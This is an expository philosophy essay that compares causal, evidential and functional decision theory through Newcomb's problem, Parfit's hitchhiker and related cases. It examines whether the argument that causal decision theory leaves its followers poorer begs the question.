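# Functional versus causal decision theory: does the argument that causal decision theory makes you poor beg the question?

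## What do causal and functional decision theory tell you to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard formulations of CDT date from the 1970s and early 1980s. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a newer rival in *Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that something runs the procedure or accurately predicts it. Evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's older competitor, is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility when you count the act itself as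 evidence.

The three theories agree whenever the only things that correlate with your act are its effects. They disagree when something correlates with the act for another reason, and the standard example is Newcomb's problem. In that problem, followers of CDT tend to end up poorer than followers of FDT, which is the main reason FDT's defenders give for preferring their theory.

### Newcomb's problem

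The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You are in front of a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Then she went away. You know all this, and you care only about the money, so dollars can stand for utility.

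| | She expected one-boxing | She expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the lower row pays $1,000 more in each column, so you do better by taking both boxes whatever the predictor did. In the jargon, two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing. The blog post *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates this with a friend who may look inside the opaque box but may not tell you what she sees. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she hopes you take both boxes. Since she would advise two-boxing in either case, the argument goes, you should do it.

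Dominance reasoning can fail, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance settles a choice only if the columns of the table do not depend on which row you pick, and decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence matters. Causal decision theorists count only causal dependence. Your choice has no effect on what is in the box, so they accept the dominance argument for two-boxing. Evidential decision theorists reject the argument because your choice is strong evidence about what is in the box.

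Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance is no independent argument for CDT, because each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if you hold the prediction fixed while varying the act, but one-boxing comes out ahead if the prediction varies too. This seems right, and it applies equally to the FDT-style dominance principle they go on to define, since a causal decision theorist has no more reason to accept that principle than a functional decision theorist has to accept the causal one.

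### One formula, read three ways

All three theories tell you to maximise expected utility. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the expected utility of an act *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

The *o* terms are the possible outcomes, *U* gives the utility of each, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The hooked arrow means "if I did *a*, this outcome would follow". The theories differ only in how they interpret that arrow, that is, in which facts they say you should let vary when you imagine different acts.

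EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a)$$

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *V* is the utility she ends up with, and "argmax" means "the act that maximizes the following quantity". To evaluate an act, she supposes she has learned that she performs it and updates her other beliefs accordingly, which preserves every correlation between the act and the world.

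CDT replaces learning with intervening:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x)$$

*G* is a graph of what causes what. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to *a*, recomputes everything the act causally affects, and leaves everything else as it was. This removes any correlation between the act and other variables that is due to a common cause.

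FDT keeps the intervention and moves it to a different place:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a))$$

The underlined expression stands for a variable in the agent's own model of the world. This variable is the output of her decision function, given the beliefs, graph and observations she actually has. She sets that output to *a* and recomputes everything that depends on it, including her own act and any good prediction of that act. The graph therefore has to record logical dependence as well as causal dependence.

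The last two formulas also differ in how they treat the observation *x*. CDT's formula conditions on *x*, so the agent discards possibilities she has seen to be false, whereas FDT's uses *x* only to help name the variable, so she discards nothing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore describe FDT as CDT with two changes. It uses a logical notion of causation, and it is "updateless", meaning that it chooses a policy (a rule saying what to do for each thing one might observe) without conditioning on what one has in fact observed. On their analysis, either change alone is enough to produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A version of CDT that chose policies rather than acts would one-box without any logical notion of causation, because the agent's policy affects the predictor's forecast through ordinary causation.

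### What each theory says the boxes are worth

Start with EDT. If you take one box, the chance that it is full is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.01, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's one-boxing figure, which is a slip; they give the correct $990,000 when they come to FDT.)

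FDT calculates the same two numbers differently. Setting the decision function's output to either "one box" or "both" makes it very probable that the predictor forecast that same choice.

Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, the act doesn't affect *p*, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. A follower of CDT who knows how she makes decisions can foresee that she will take both boxes. She expects that the predictor foresaw this too, so her *p* is about 0.01.

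| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT and FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if *p* = 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if *p* = 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The 99% is more than the example needs. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation as soon as it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, since a thousandth of a million dollars is what you give up by leaving the other box. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and her accuracy is *q*, then the box is full with probability *q* given one-boxing and 1 − *q* given two-boxing. The condition becomes

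$$q - (1-q) > 0.001, \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.5005$$

FDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is just over 50.05% or higher. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* does the same calculation for a prisoner's dilemma against a near-duplicate of oneself, with the same payoffs, and suggests that Newcomb-like situations may be fairly common, since most people are at least slightly informative about one another. CDT has no such threshold, because on its calculation two-boxing keeps its $1,000 advantage even when the predictor is certain to be right.

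### Two calculators and a lesion

FDT needs a relation that links your choice to a prediction of it without linking everything that happens to correlate. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent if both would be different had a computation they share produced a different output, whether or not one event causes the other.

Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be confident that the other will too. Neither display causes the other, yet it would be odd to imagine one of them correctly giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Causal dependence is a special case of this kind of dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.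 Coincidences don't count. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green. On this picture, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has something like a second calculator, a model of the person choosing. If she follows FDT, she refuses to imagine her own answer changing while the model's answer stays the same.

The smoking lesion shows what FDT leaves out. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. You can't tell whether you have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should you smoke?

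The smoking lesion problem has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, and EDT's calculation is the same apart from the labels, so on a simple reading EDT recommends not smoking. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't change your chance of cancer. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion contains no model of your reasoning and you would be equally likely to have cancer if your decision function had a different output. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking here, which neither EDT nor CDT does in its standard form.

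The example is shaky. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence": a smoker would notice the craving, and once you know about your craving, your choice gives no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the case requires people who are ignorant of their own desires. They call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. The case still helps show how FDT differs from both other theories, since FDT ignores some correlations that EDT counts and counts some that CDT ignores.

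### Supposing a false piece of mathematics

FDT's formula has a difficulty that the calculator example makes easy to miss. Suppose that your decision function, given your beliefs and this problem, outputs "one box". That it does so is a mathematical fact and could not have been otherwise. To evaluate two-boxing, you must suppose that the same function on the same input outputs "both", which is false in the way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of how to evaluate one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also grant that FDT needs a full theory of such conditionals and that none exists.

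The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that mathematicians doing a proof by contradiction accept anything that follows from the false supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's supposition works the same way, then had FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would contain a million, and it would contain a round square, so no expected utility could be calculated. Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic has beliefs that break the laws of probability, since the arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. Finally, he asks whether you may hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when you suppose that it gives a different answer in this one.

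Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas a follower of FDT who has worked out what FDT recommends knows that it does not recommend the alternative. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives a better reply. "If there were a small counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, this program would have found it" is clearly meaningful, so everyone needs an account of such sentences. Lacking one need not prevent us from stating FDT informally, since CDT could have been stated informally, and correctly, before anyone had a decent theory of causation.

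The older theories are not fully settled either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) says that deep questions remain open about counterfactuals in general, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) builds a formal framework to give EDT and CDT unambiguous definitions. But a follower of CDT could in principle learn what her acts cause by running a randomised trial. She would assign acts by lot to agents like herself, in a way that the predictor could not foresee, and record what they win. MacDermott and colleagues find no counterpart for logical dependence, because nobody can yet say how a follower of FDT would discover what she needs to know, "even in principle".

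Kocurek (2024), a self-described causal decision theorist, gives the most constructive treatment in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He argues that most people can avoid the impossible supposition. Few of us know which function we run, so we can ask what would happen if our decision procedure, whichever one it is, were to output two-boxing. This is possible because we might have run a different procedure, and supposing it still yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The difficulty returns for agents who are certain which function they run, such as an artificial agent with access to its own source code or a philosopher fully convinced of FDT. Kocurek thinks the clash with the laws of probability can be resolved for these agents, and he lists several accounts of counterpossibles that might work. He leaves open which account to adopt and how an agent should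 learn which dependencies hold.

### A predictor who has no model of you

Until someone fills the gap, it is partly unsettled what FDT recommends, and therefore what its followers earn. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a predictor who relies on nationality alone. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, she fills the box for Scots and leaves it empty for the English. She runs nothing like your decision function, so on the natural reading FDT treats her success as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would two-box in most versions of the problem that motivates it. He adds that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

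Levinstein and Soares accept the verdict in a parallel case, in which the predictor goes only by eye colour. The verdict is also less embarrassing than it looks. If you know that you are Scottish and that the predictor used only nationality, your choice is no evidence about the box, so EDT also tells you to take both. If you don't know her method, a small suspicion that she has a model of you is enough to restore one-boxing. Suppose you give probability *r* to her having a 99% accurate model of you, and the remaining probability to her using something like nationality. Changing your function's output then changes the chance of a full box by 0.98 × *r*, which exceeds the required 0.001 once *r* is a little over 0.1%. FDT therefore advises you to two-box only if you are nearly certain that she has no model of you.

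It remains unclear which things depend on your decision function. Levinstein and Soares hold that a reliable appointment book listing where you will be tomorrow does, even though a book computes nothing, but that eye colour does not. MacAskill also gives the example of a predictor who has only studied how you behaved in other situations. Your past acts were outputs of your decision function too, but on different inputs, and Schwarz's question was whether such acts would have been different if the function had a different output today. There may not even be a fact about which function you run. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and omits it wherever ours shows one. It computes the same sums as ours if the sign means "positive" there, and different ones if it means "negative", and nothing in the machinery determines which it means.

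Suppose the predictor who studies past behaviour is right 99% of the time about every kind of person, and you will meet her only once. If her forecast counts as depending on your decision function, FDT tells you to one-box, and its followers average $990,000. If it doesn't, FDT tells you to two-box, and its followers average $11,000, the same as CDT's followers.

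## What exactly is the argument that causal decision theory makes you poor?

Defenders of CDT don't dispute that its followers end up far poorer than FDT's when the predictor in Newcomb's problem models people accurately. According to the wealth argument, this gap is evidence about rationality, because a good theory of choice shouldn't leave its followers foreseeably poorer than people who reject it. Philosophers first used the argument to support EDT, nearly forty years before FDT was introduced.

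### From a taunt to a numbered argument

Two of the best-known early discussions come from the argument's opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, separated EDT from CDT by distinguishing how good the news of an act would be from how effectively the act would promote the agent's goals. They sided with CDT, so they had to explain why people who follow EDT leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars. They answered that a good enough predictor can choose to reward irrationality, and that the predictor in Newcomb's problem does so.

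*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) gave the argument its usual name. Lewis reports that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the box was already empty when they chose. He also asked whether everyone ought to accept Gibbard and Harper's answer, and concluded with regret that one-boxers need not.

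Lewis imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make whatever choice EDT counts as irrational. If you believe him, making that choice becomes excellent evidence that a million is waiting for you, so EDT counts it as rational after all, and the story contradicts itself. A follower of EDT can therefore never expect what she regards as irrationality to pay so well, though it might do so by surprise. Lewis called the result "a standoff", because she can consistently keep treating wealth as a sign of rationality and the two-boxer can consistently keep denying that it is one.

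Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published a more explicit version in 2012, which *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) reproduces in order to attack it. They argue that one-boxing has higher average returns than two-boxing in Newcomb problems, and that everyone can see this. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better, and CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. To conclude that one-boxing is rational, Ahmed and Price need the further premise that if everyone knows the strategy CDT calls irrational will do better on average, it is rational to play that strategy. The word "foreseeably" rules out lucky successes, such as staking your house on a roulette number and winning.

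Yudkowsky and Soares argue in prose, and they compare theories where Ahmed and Price compare acts. In numbered form, their argument is:

1. In Newcomb's problem and problems like it, followers of FDT foreseeably get more utility than followers of CDT.
2. If the followers of one theory foreseeably get more utility than the followers of another, the first is the better theory of rational choice.
3. So FDT is a better theory of rational choice than CDT.

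The dispute is over the second premise. Lewis grants that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and says that two-boxers knew this would happen, but he denies that riches of this kind measure rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves apply the premise only to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. They point out that in an unfair problem, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT and nothing to anyone else.

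Comparing followers of theories gives different results from comparing acts. In MacAskill's example, a predictor fills the box for Scots and leaves it empty for the English. Suppose equal numbers of each play, and 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, as everyone can see in advance. Yet FDT tells a Scot who knows the predictor's method to take both boxes. If an act's average winnings showed that it was rational, this case would count against FDT as well as CDT. A defender of FDT has to answer much as Lewis did, that the one-boxers are rich because most of them are Scots. The numbered version avoids the problem, because a Scot who follows FDT wins the same amount as a Scot who follows CDT.

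### Parfit's hitchhiker

FDT's defenders can also use the argument in cases where EDT does as badly as CDT. The best known comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert when a driver stops. She offers you a lift to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she drives off without you, you lose the equivalent of $1,000,000. If she takes you to the city, should you pay once you're there?

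Anyone in this position will say that she intends to pay. If you really would pay, the driver believes you 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time she mistakes you for a liar and leaves you there. Your average loss is

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}990$$

If you would refuse once you reached the city, she catches the lie 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time you get a free ride. Your average loss is

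$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$0 = \$990{,}000$$

As in Newcomb's problem, the driver's predictions can be much less accurate than this. People who would pay do better on average as long as she is right more than about 50.025% of the time.

Under CDT, you should not pay, because you are already in the city and paying gains you nothing. EDT gives the same result, because it conditions on everything you have observed, including your safe arrival, so paying is evidence only that you will be $1,000 poorer. Followers of either theory can work this out in the desert, so they know they are lying when they promise to pay, and the driver usually knows it too.

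According to FDT, you should pay. You evaluate each possible output of your decision function without ruling out that the driver left you behind. If the output is "pay", she very probably believed you, and if it is "refuse", she very probably didn't. Followers of FDT therefore lose $10,990 on average, while followers of either other theory lose $990,000.

### Two full boxes

Many people think you should pay the driver, but far fewer agree with FDT's verdict in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). This time you can see into both boxes. The predictor, again 99% accurate, put $1,000,000 in the larger box if and only if she expected that, on seeing both boxes full, you would leave the $1,000 in the smaller one. You see that both are full. Under CDT and EDT, you should take everything, since this gets you $1,001,000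 rather than $1,000,000, whereas under FDT you should leave the $1,000.

Suppose you are someone who would leave it. The predictor gets you right 99% of the time, and you collect $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time you find the larger box empty and take the $1,000. If you are someone who would take both full boxes, she leaves the larger box empty 99% of the time. The averages are

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}000 = \$990{,}010$$

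$$0.01 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's, and the figures support this. If we add $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's averages, the loss of $10,990 becomes a gain of $990,010, and the loss of $990,000 becomes a gain of $11,000. Dying in the desert corresponds to finding the larger box empty and leaving with $1,000, and reaching the city without paying corresponds to taking both boxes when both are full.

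Some philosophers still think that you should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of the way the stories are told. Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money you would leave behind, while the hitchhiker case draws attention to death. The hitchhiker who refuses to pay is also betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that we shouldn't put much trust in intuitions so sensitive to framing. This seems right, but it doesn't favour FDT. If the two problems are equivalent, the verdicts should match, and a causal decision theorist can make them match by refusing to pay. She can say that the hitchhiker case misleads us because we think people should keep their promises whether or not they benefit.

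The result also depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing two full boxes. Suppose she instead forecast simply whether you would take one box, and that you would take one on seeing the million but both on seeing an empty box. If she fills the larger box, you take one, and if she leaves it empty, you take both. Her forecast is right either way, so her accuracy no longer settles what you win. To be confident of a full box, you would have to be disposed to take one box whatever you saw. You would then average $990,000, but 1% of the time you would leave the $1,000 behind and take an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares's version never requires this, since what you would do on seeing an empty box has no bearing on the forecast.

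### Why the argument works better for FDT than for EDT

The averages in the three problems are as follows.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |

While EDT was CDT's only serious rival, the wealth argument didn't clearly favor either theory. EDT did better in Newcomb's problem, but CDT did better in the smoking lesion, and Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently both one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares say it was natural to use dominance to choose between the theories instead. They think FDT makes this unnecessary, because it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in both problems.

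Weatherson describes a game that counts against EDT without requiring anyone to be ignorant of her own desires. Before a fair coin is tossed, a demon predicts, almost infallibly, whether you would say "up" or "down" if it landed heads, and which you would say if it landed tails. You then see how the coin lands, but the demon doesn't. You say "up" or "down", and he guesses how the coin landed. If it landed heads, saying "up" pays 40 units if he guesses right and 400 if he guesses wrong, and every theory recommends it. The theories disagree about what you should say if the coin landed tails.

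If you plan to say "down" on tails and "up" on heads, your announcement reveals the coin and the demon guesses correctly. You get 44 on tails and 40 on heads, an average of 42. If you plan to say "up" both times, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so you average 34 on tails and 220 on heads, or 127 overall. But once an EDT agent has seen tails, it says "down", because 44 is more than 34.

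One current version of CDT recommends saying "up" both times, so here the wealth argument favours a causal theory over EDT. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument. He doesn't claim that the game vindicates the causal theory, whose followers come out ahead partly by accident. If the 400 were any smaller positive number, the theory would still recommend "up" both times, but below 60 its followers would average less than EDT's.

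FDT's followers do well in both versions. On seeing tails, a follower of FDT considers that saying "down" would change how the demon interprets "up" on heads. She says "up" when the prize is 400 and would say "down" if it were below 60. According to Weatherson, the wealth argument evaluates theories by how well off you would have been if you had adopted them at the start, whereas followers of EDT and the causal theory choose by considering only what can still happen. Followers of FDT also choose from the standpoint of the start, so its defenders can use the argument without this inconsistency. Weatherson says that nothing in his paper counts against their doing so, though he thinks there are other arguments against such theories, especially in cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

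### More utility by what measure?

MacAskill complains in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what "getting more utility" means. He lists passages in which they compare average winnings when an agent faces the same problem repeatedly, the utility that followers of a theory get over their lives, winnings "in expectation" without saying when the expectation is formed, and winnings in possible worlds other than the agent's own. These measures mostly agree in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

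Yudkowsky and Soares's official measure is the average over repetitions. In the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor instead has a track record with different people. She has been right 100 times out of 100, and everyone who took both boxes left with only $1,000. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica holds that long-run riches are evidence of rationality provided that you repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way. These repetitions pose Newcomb's problem only if your choice in one round has no effect on the predictions in later rounds. If the predictor learned from your earlier choices, taking one box today would cause her to fill the box tomorrow, and CDT would tell you to take one box in every round but the last.

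The expected winnings of someone who adopts a theory are a different quantity, because adoption happens at a particular time. Adopting FDT before the predictor studies you causes her to expect one-boxing, so CDT recommends it. Adopting FDT after she has filled the boxes is a mistake according to CDT, because it loses you $1,000. The adopter's winnings also cover a whole lifetime, and MacAskill thinks this quantity is what Yudkowsky and Soares most often have in mind. He objects that the best theory to adopt then depends on what the world is like, since you would do badly by adopting FDT in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. He adds that no human brain could perform any of the three theories' calculations at every moment, so the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rules of thumb.

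In reply to MacAskill's post, the decision theorist Abram Demski offers a more precise measure. He would rank policies by their prior expected utility, which is calculated with the probabilities you hold before observing anything in the problem. MacAskill objects that if you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, you surely shouldn't choose avocado because your prior favoured it. Demski answers that the measure applies to policies, and that "take whichever you turn out to like" has a higher prior expected utility than "take avocado whatever happens". This answers the sandwich objection, because the best policy there is to do what your evidence favours. But in the transparent Newcomb problem, the best policy is to leave $1,000 that you can see is yours to take.

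Suppose 10,000 followers of FDT and 10,000 followers of CDT face the transparent problem. About 9,900 of FDT's followers and about 100 of CDT's find both boxes full. On average, FDT's followers win far more. But among people who see two full boxes, CDT's followers leave with $1,001,000 each and FDT's with $1,000,000. The result depends on the comparison class, the set of situations you count as the same problem when you compare winnings. The same reversal occurs among hitchhikers who have reached the city, where those who refuse to pay are $1,000 better off.

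Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to what you would wish for someone you love. They say that supporters of all three theories can agree that it would be "great news" to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think it would be strange if another theory were correct and you had to hide the textbooks in case she read them, became rational and did worse. MacAskill replies that what you should hope for depends on what you know, even when her own situation is the same. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem and doesn't know what is in the opaque box. If you don't know either, you should hope that she follows FDT or EDT. If you do know, you should hope that she follows CDT, since she will then leave with $1,000 more.

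A causal decision theorist can also accept that it would be great news to learn that your daughter is a one-boxer, since she is then probably about to be rich. It is EDT that evaluates acts by such news. The example of the textbooks is harder to dismiss. If a parent gives her daughter a book on FDT before the predictor makes the forecast, the gift may cause the box to be full, so by CDT's own standard the parent has done her daughter a favour.

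### What the other arguments owe to this one

Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem. The first concerns precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance to a later act. Followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew early enough that they would face the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. The second argument is that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the larger box is full, although rational agents should never expect free information to harm them.

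Yudkowsky and Soares then say that the argument from utility gives these two arguments "their teeth". They would plausibly endorse binding or blinding yourself if people needed to do so to get more utility. The precommitment argument depends on the argument from utility because CDT treats binding yourself and leaving the $1,000 differently. CDT recommends binding yourself before the forecast because doing so affects what the predictor puts in the box. Leaving the $1,000 afterwards has no such effect, so a follower of CDT can approve of binding herself and still refuse to leave the money without contradicting herself. To connect the two acts, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents who predictably act as they would have bound themselves to act tend to get rich. That persuades only someone who already accepts the second premise of the wealth argument.

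## Did two-boxers choose badly, or were they offered less?

The wealth argument treats the gap in winnings between one-boxers and two-boxers as a measure of how well each group chose. Defenders of CDT reply that winnings also depend on the options available. They say one-boxers are rich because they had better options, and two-boxers did as well as anyone could have with worse ones.

This is what Lewis meant by saying that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. He adopts Gibbard and Harper's answer about rewarding irrationality, but changes "reward" to "pre-reward" because "reward" might suggest that one-boxing causes the payout. He also notes that the two sides are persuaded by different conditionals. One-boxers think "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", which is true of nearly all of them, while two-boxers think "if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than if I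 took both", which is true of everyone who plays.

The philosopher James Joyce developed the reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expects to refuse a further $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich. When she asks Rachel, who took it, why she isn't rich too, Rachel says that she is not the type of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She adds that she and the psychologist both knew this, so she reasonably believed that $1,000 was the most she could get.

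Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses. Joyce thinks Rachel can and should say yes, because being that type would have made her rich. But Rachel is wishing for the options Irene had, and she can still think Irene used them badly.

### Two hundred people, sorted two ways

Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor who is right about 99 people in each group.

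| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers, but within either of the middle columns, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. Both comparisons are correct because the two groups are spread so differently across the columns. The one-boxers' opaque boxes held $990,000 on average and the two-boxers' held $10,000, so one-boxers were $980,000 ahead before anyone chose. They then gave up $1,000 each by leaving the transparent box.

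Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital that takes the most serious cases can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it does better with both serious and mild cases. A patient choosing between the hospitals should look at the death rate for people in her condition, because her condition won't depend on which hospital she picks. The causal decision theorist says you should treat the contents of the opaque box like the patient's condition. A one-boxer will object to sorting people by what was in their boxes, and whether that sorting is neutral is a separate question.

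The causal decision theorist's comparison doesn't depend on the one lucky two-boxer in the table. If the predictor were always right, there would be no such two-boxer, and no one-boxer with an empty box. Some philosophers think that one-boxing is then clearly rational, because you are in effect choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Howard Sobel with the causal decision theorist's answer, that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. But with a perfect predictor nobody ever gets both the million and the thousand, so this claim is entirely about what one-boxers would have received if they had taken both boxes.

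### Rich people with blue eyes

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) supports the reply with a game without a predictor. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that your eyes are blue, and he is rarely wrong. Blue, who has blue eyes, and Green, who has green eyes, play every month. Blue takes only the opaque box, and Green takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 a month and Green $1,000. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 every time, and Green could not have done better than she did. Schwarz gives a more familiar example in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*. Nearly everyone who flies first class is rich, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

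Wells rejects two versions of the wealth argument. The first starts from the premises that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that an act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return, and concludes that one-boxing is rational. With the 90% accurate predictor that Wells uses here, the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Wells objects that the second premise begs the question. Expected return in this sense weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. That is EDT's formula, so accepting the premise means accepting EDT, which causal decision theorists reject.

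This seems right, and switching to FDT would not repair the argument. A defender of FDT could calculate the return by supposing that her decision function has a certain output, but then the premise would amount to the claim that FDT is correct.

The other version starts from something both sides accept, that one-boxers end up richer, and claims that the best explanation is that they choose rationally. Wells answers that the same reasoning would vindicate Blue, whose wealth is best explained by the fact that people with blue eyes usually get a full box. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells says that the best explanation of one-boxers' wealth is then that people with E usually get a full box.

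The example of Blue shows that a gap in wealth can have nothing to do with rationality, but one-boxers can accept that. As with the predictor who relies on nationality, EDT and FDT both tell Blue to take both boxes, since she knows her eye colour and it doesn't depend on her decision function. So Wells still has to show that E is like eye colour. If E is a trait that just happens to accompany one-boxing, FDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But if the scan works by detecting how you make decisions, E is a physical trace of your decision procedure. Someone who follows FDT will then say that people with E get full boxes because of how they decide, which is the point she was trying to explain.

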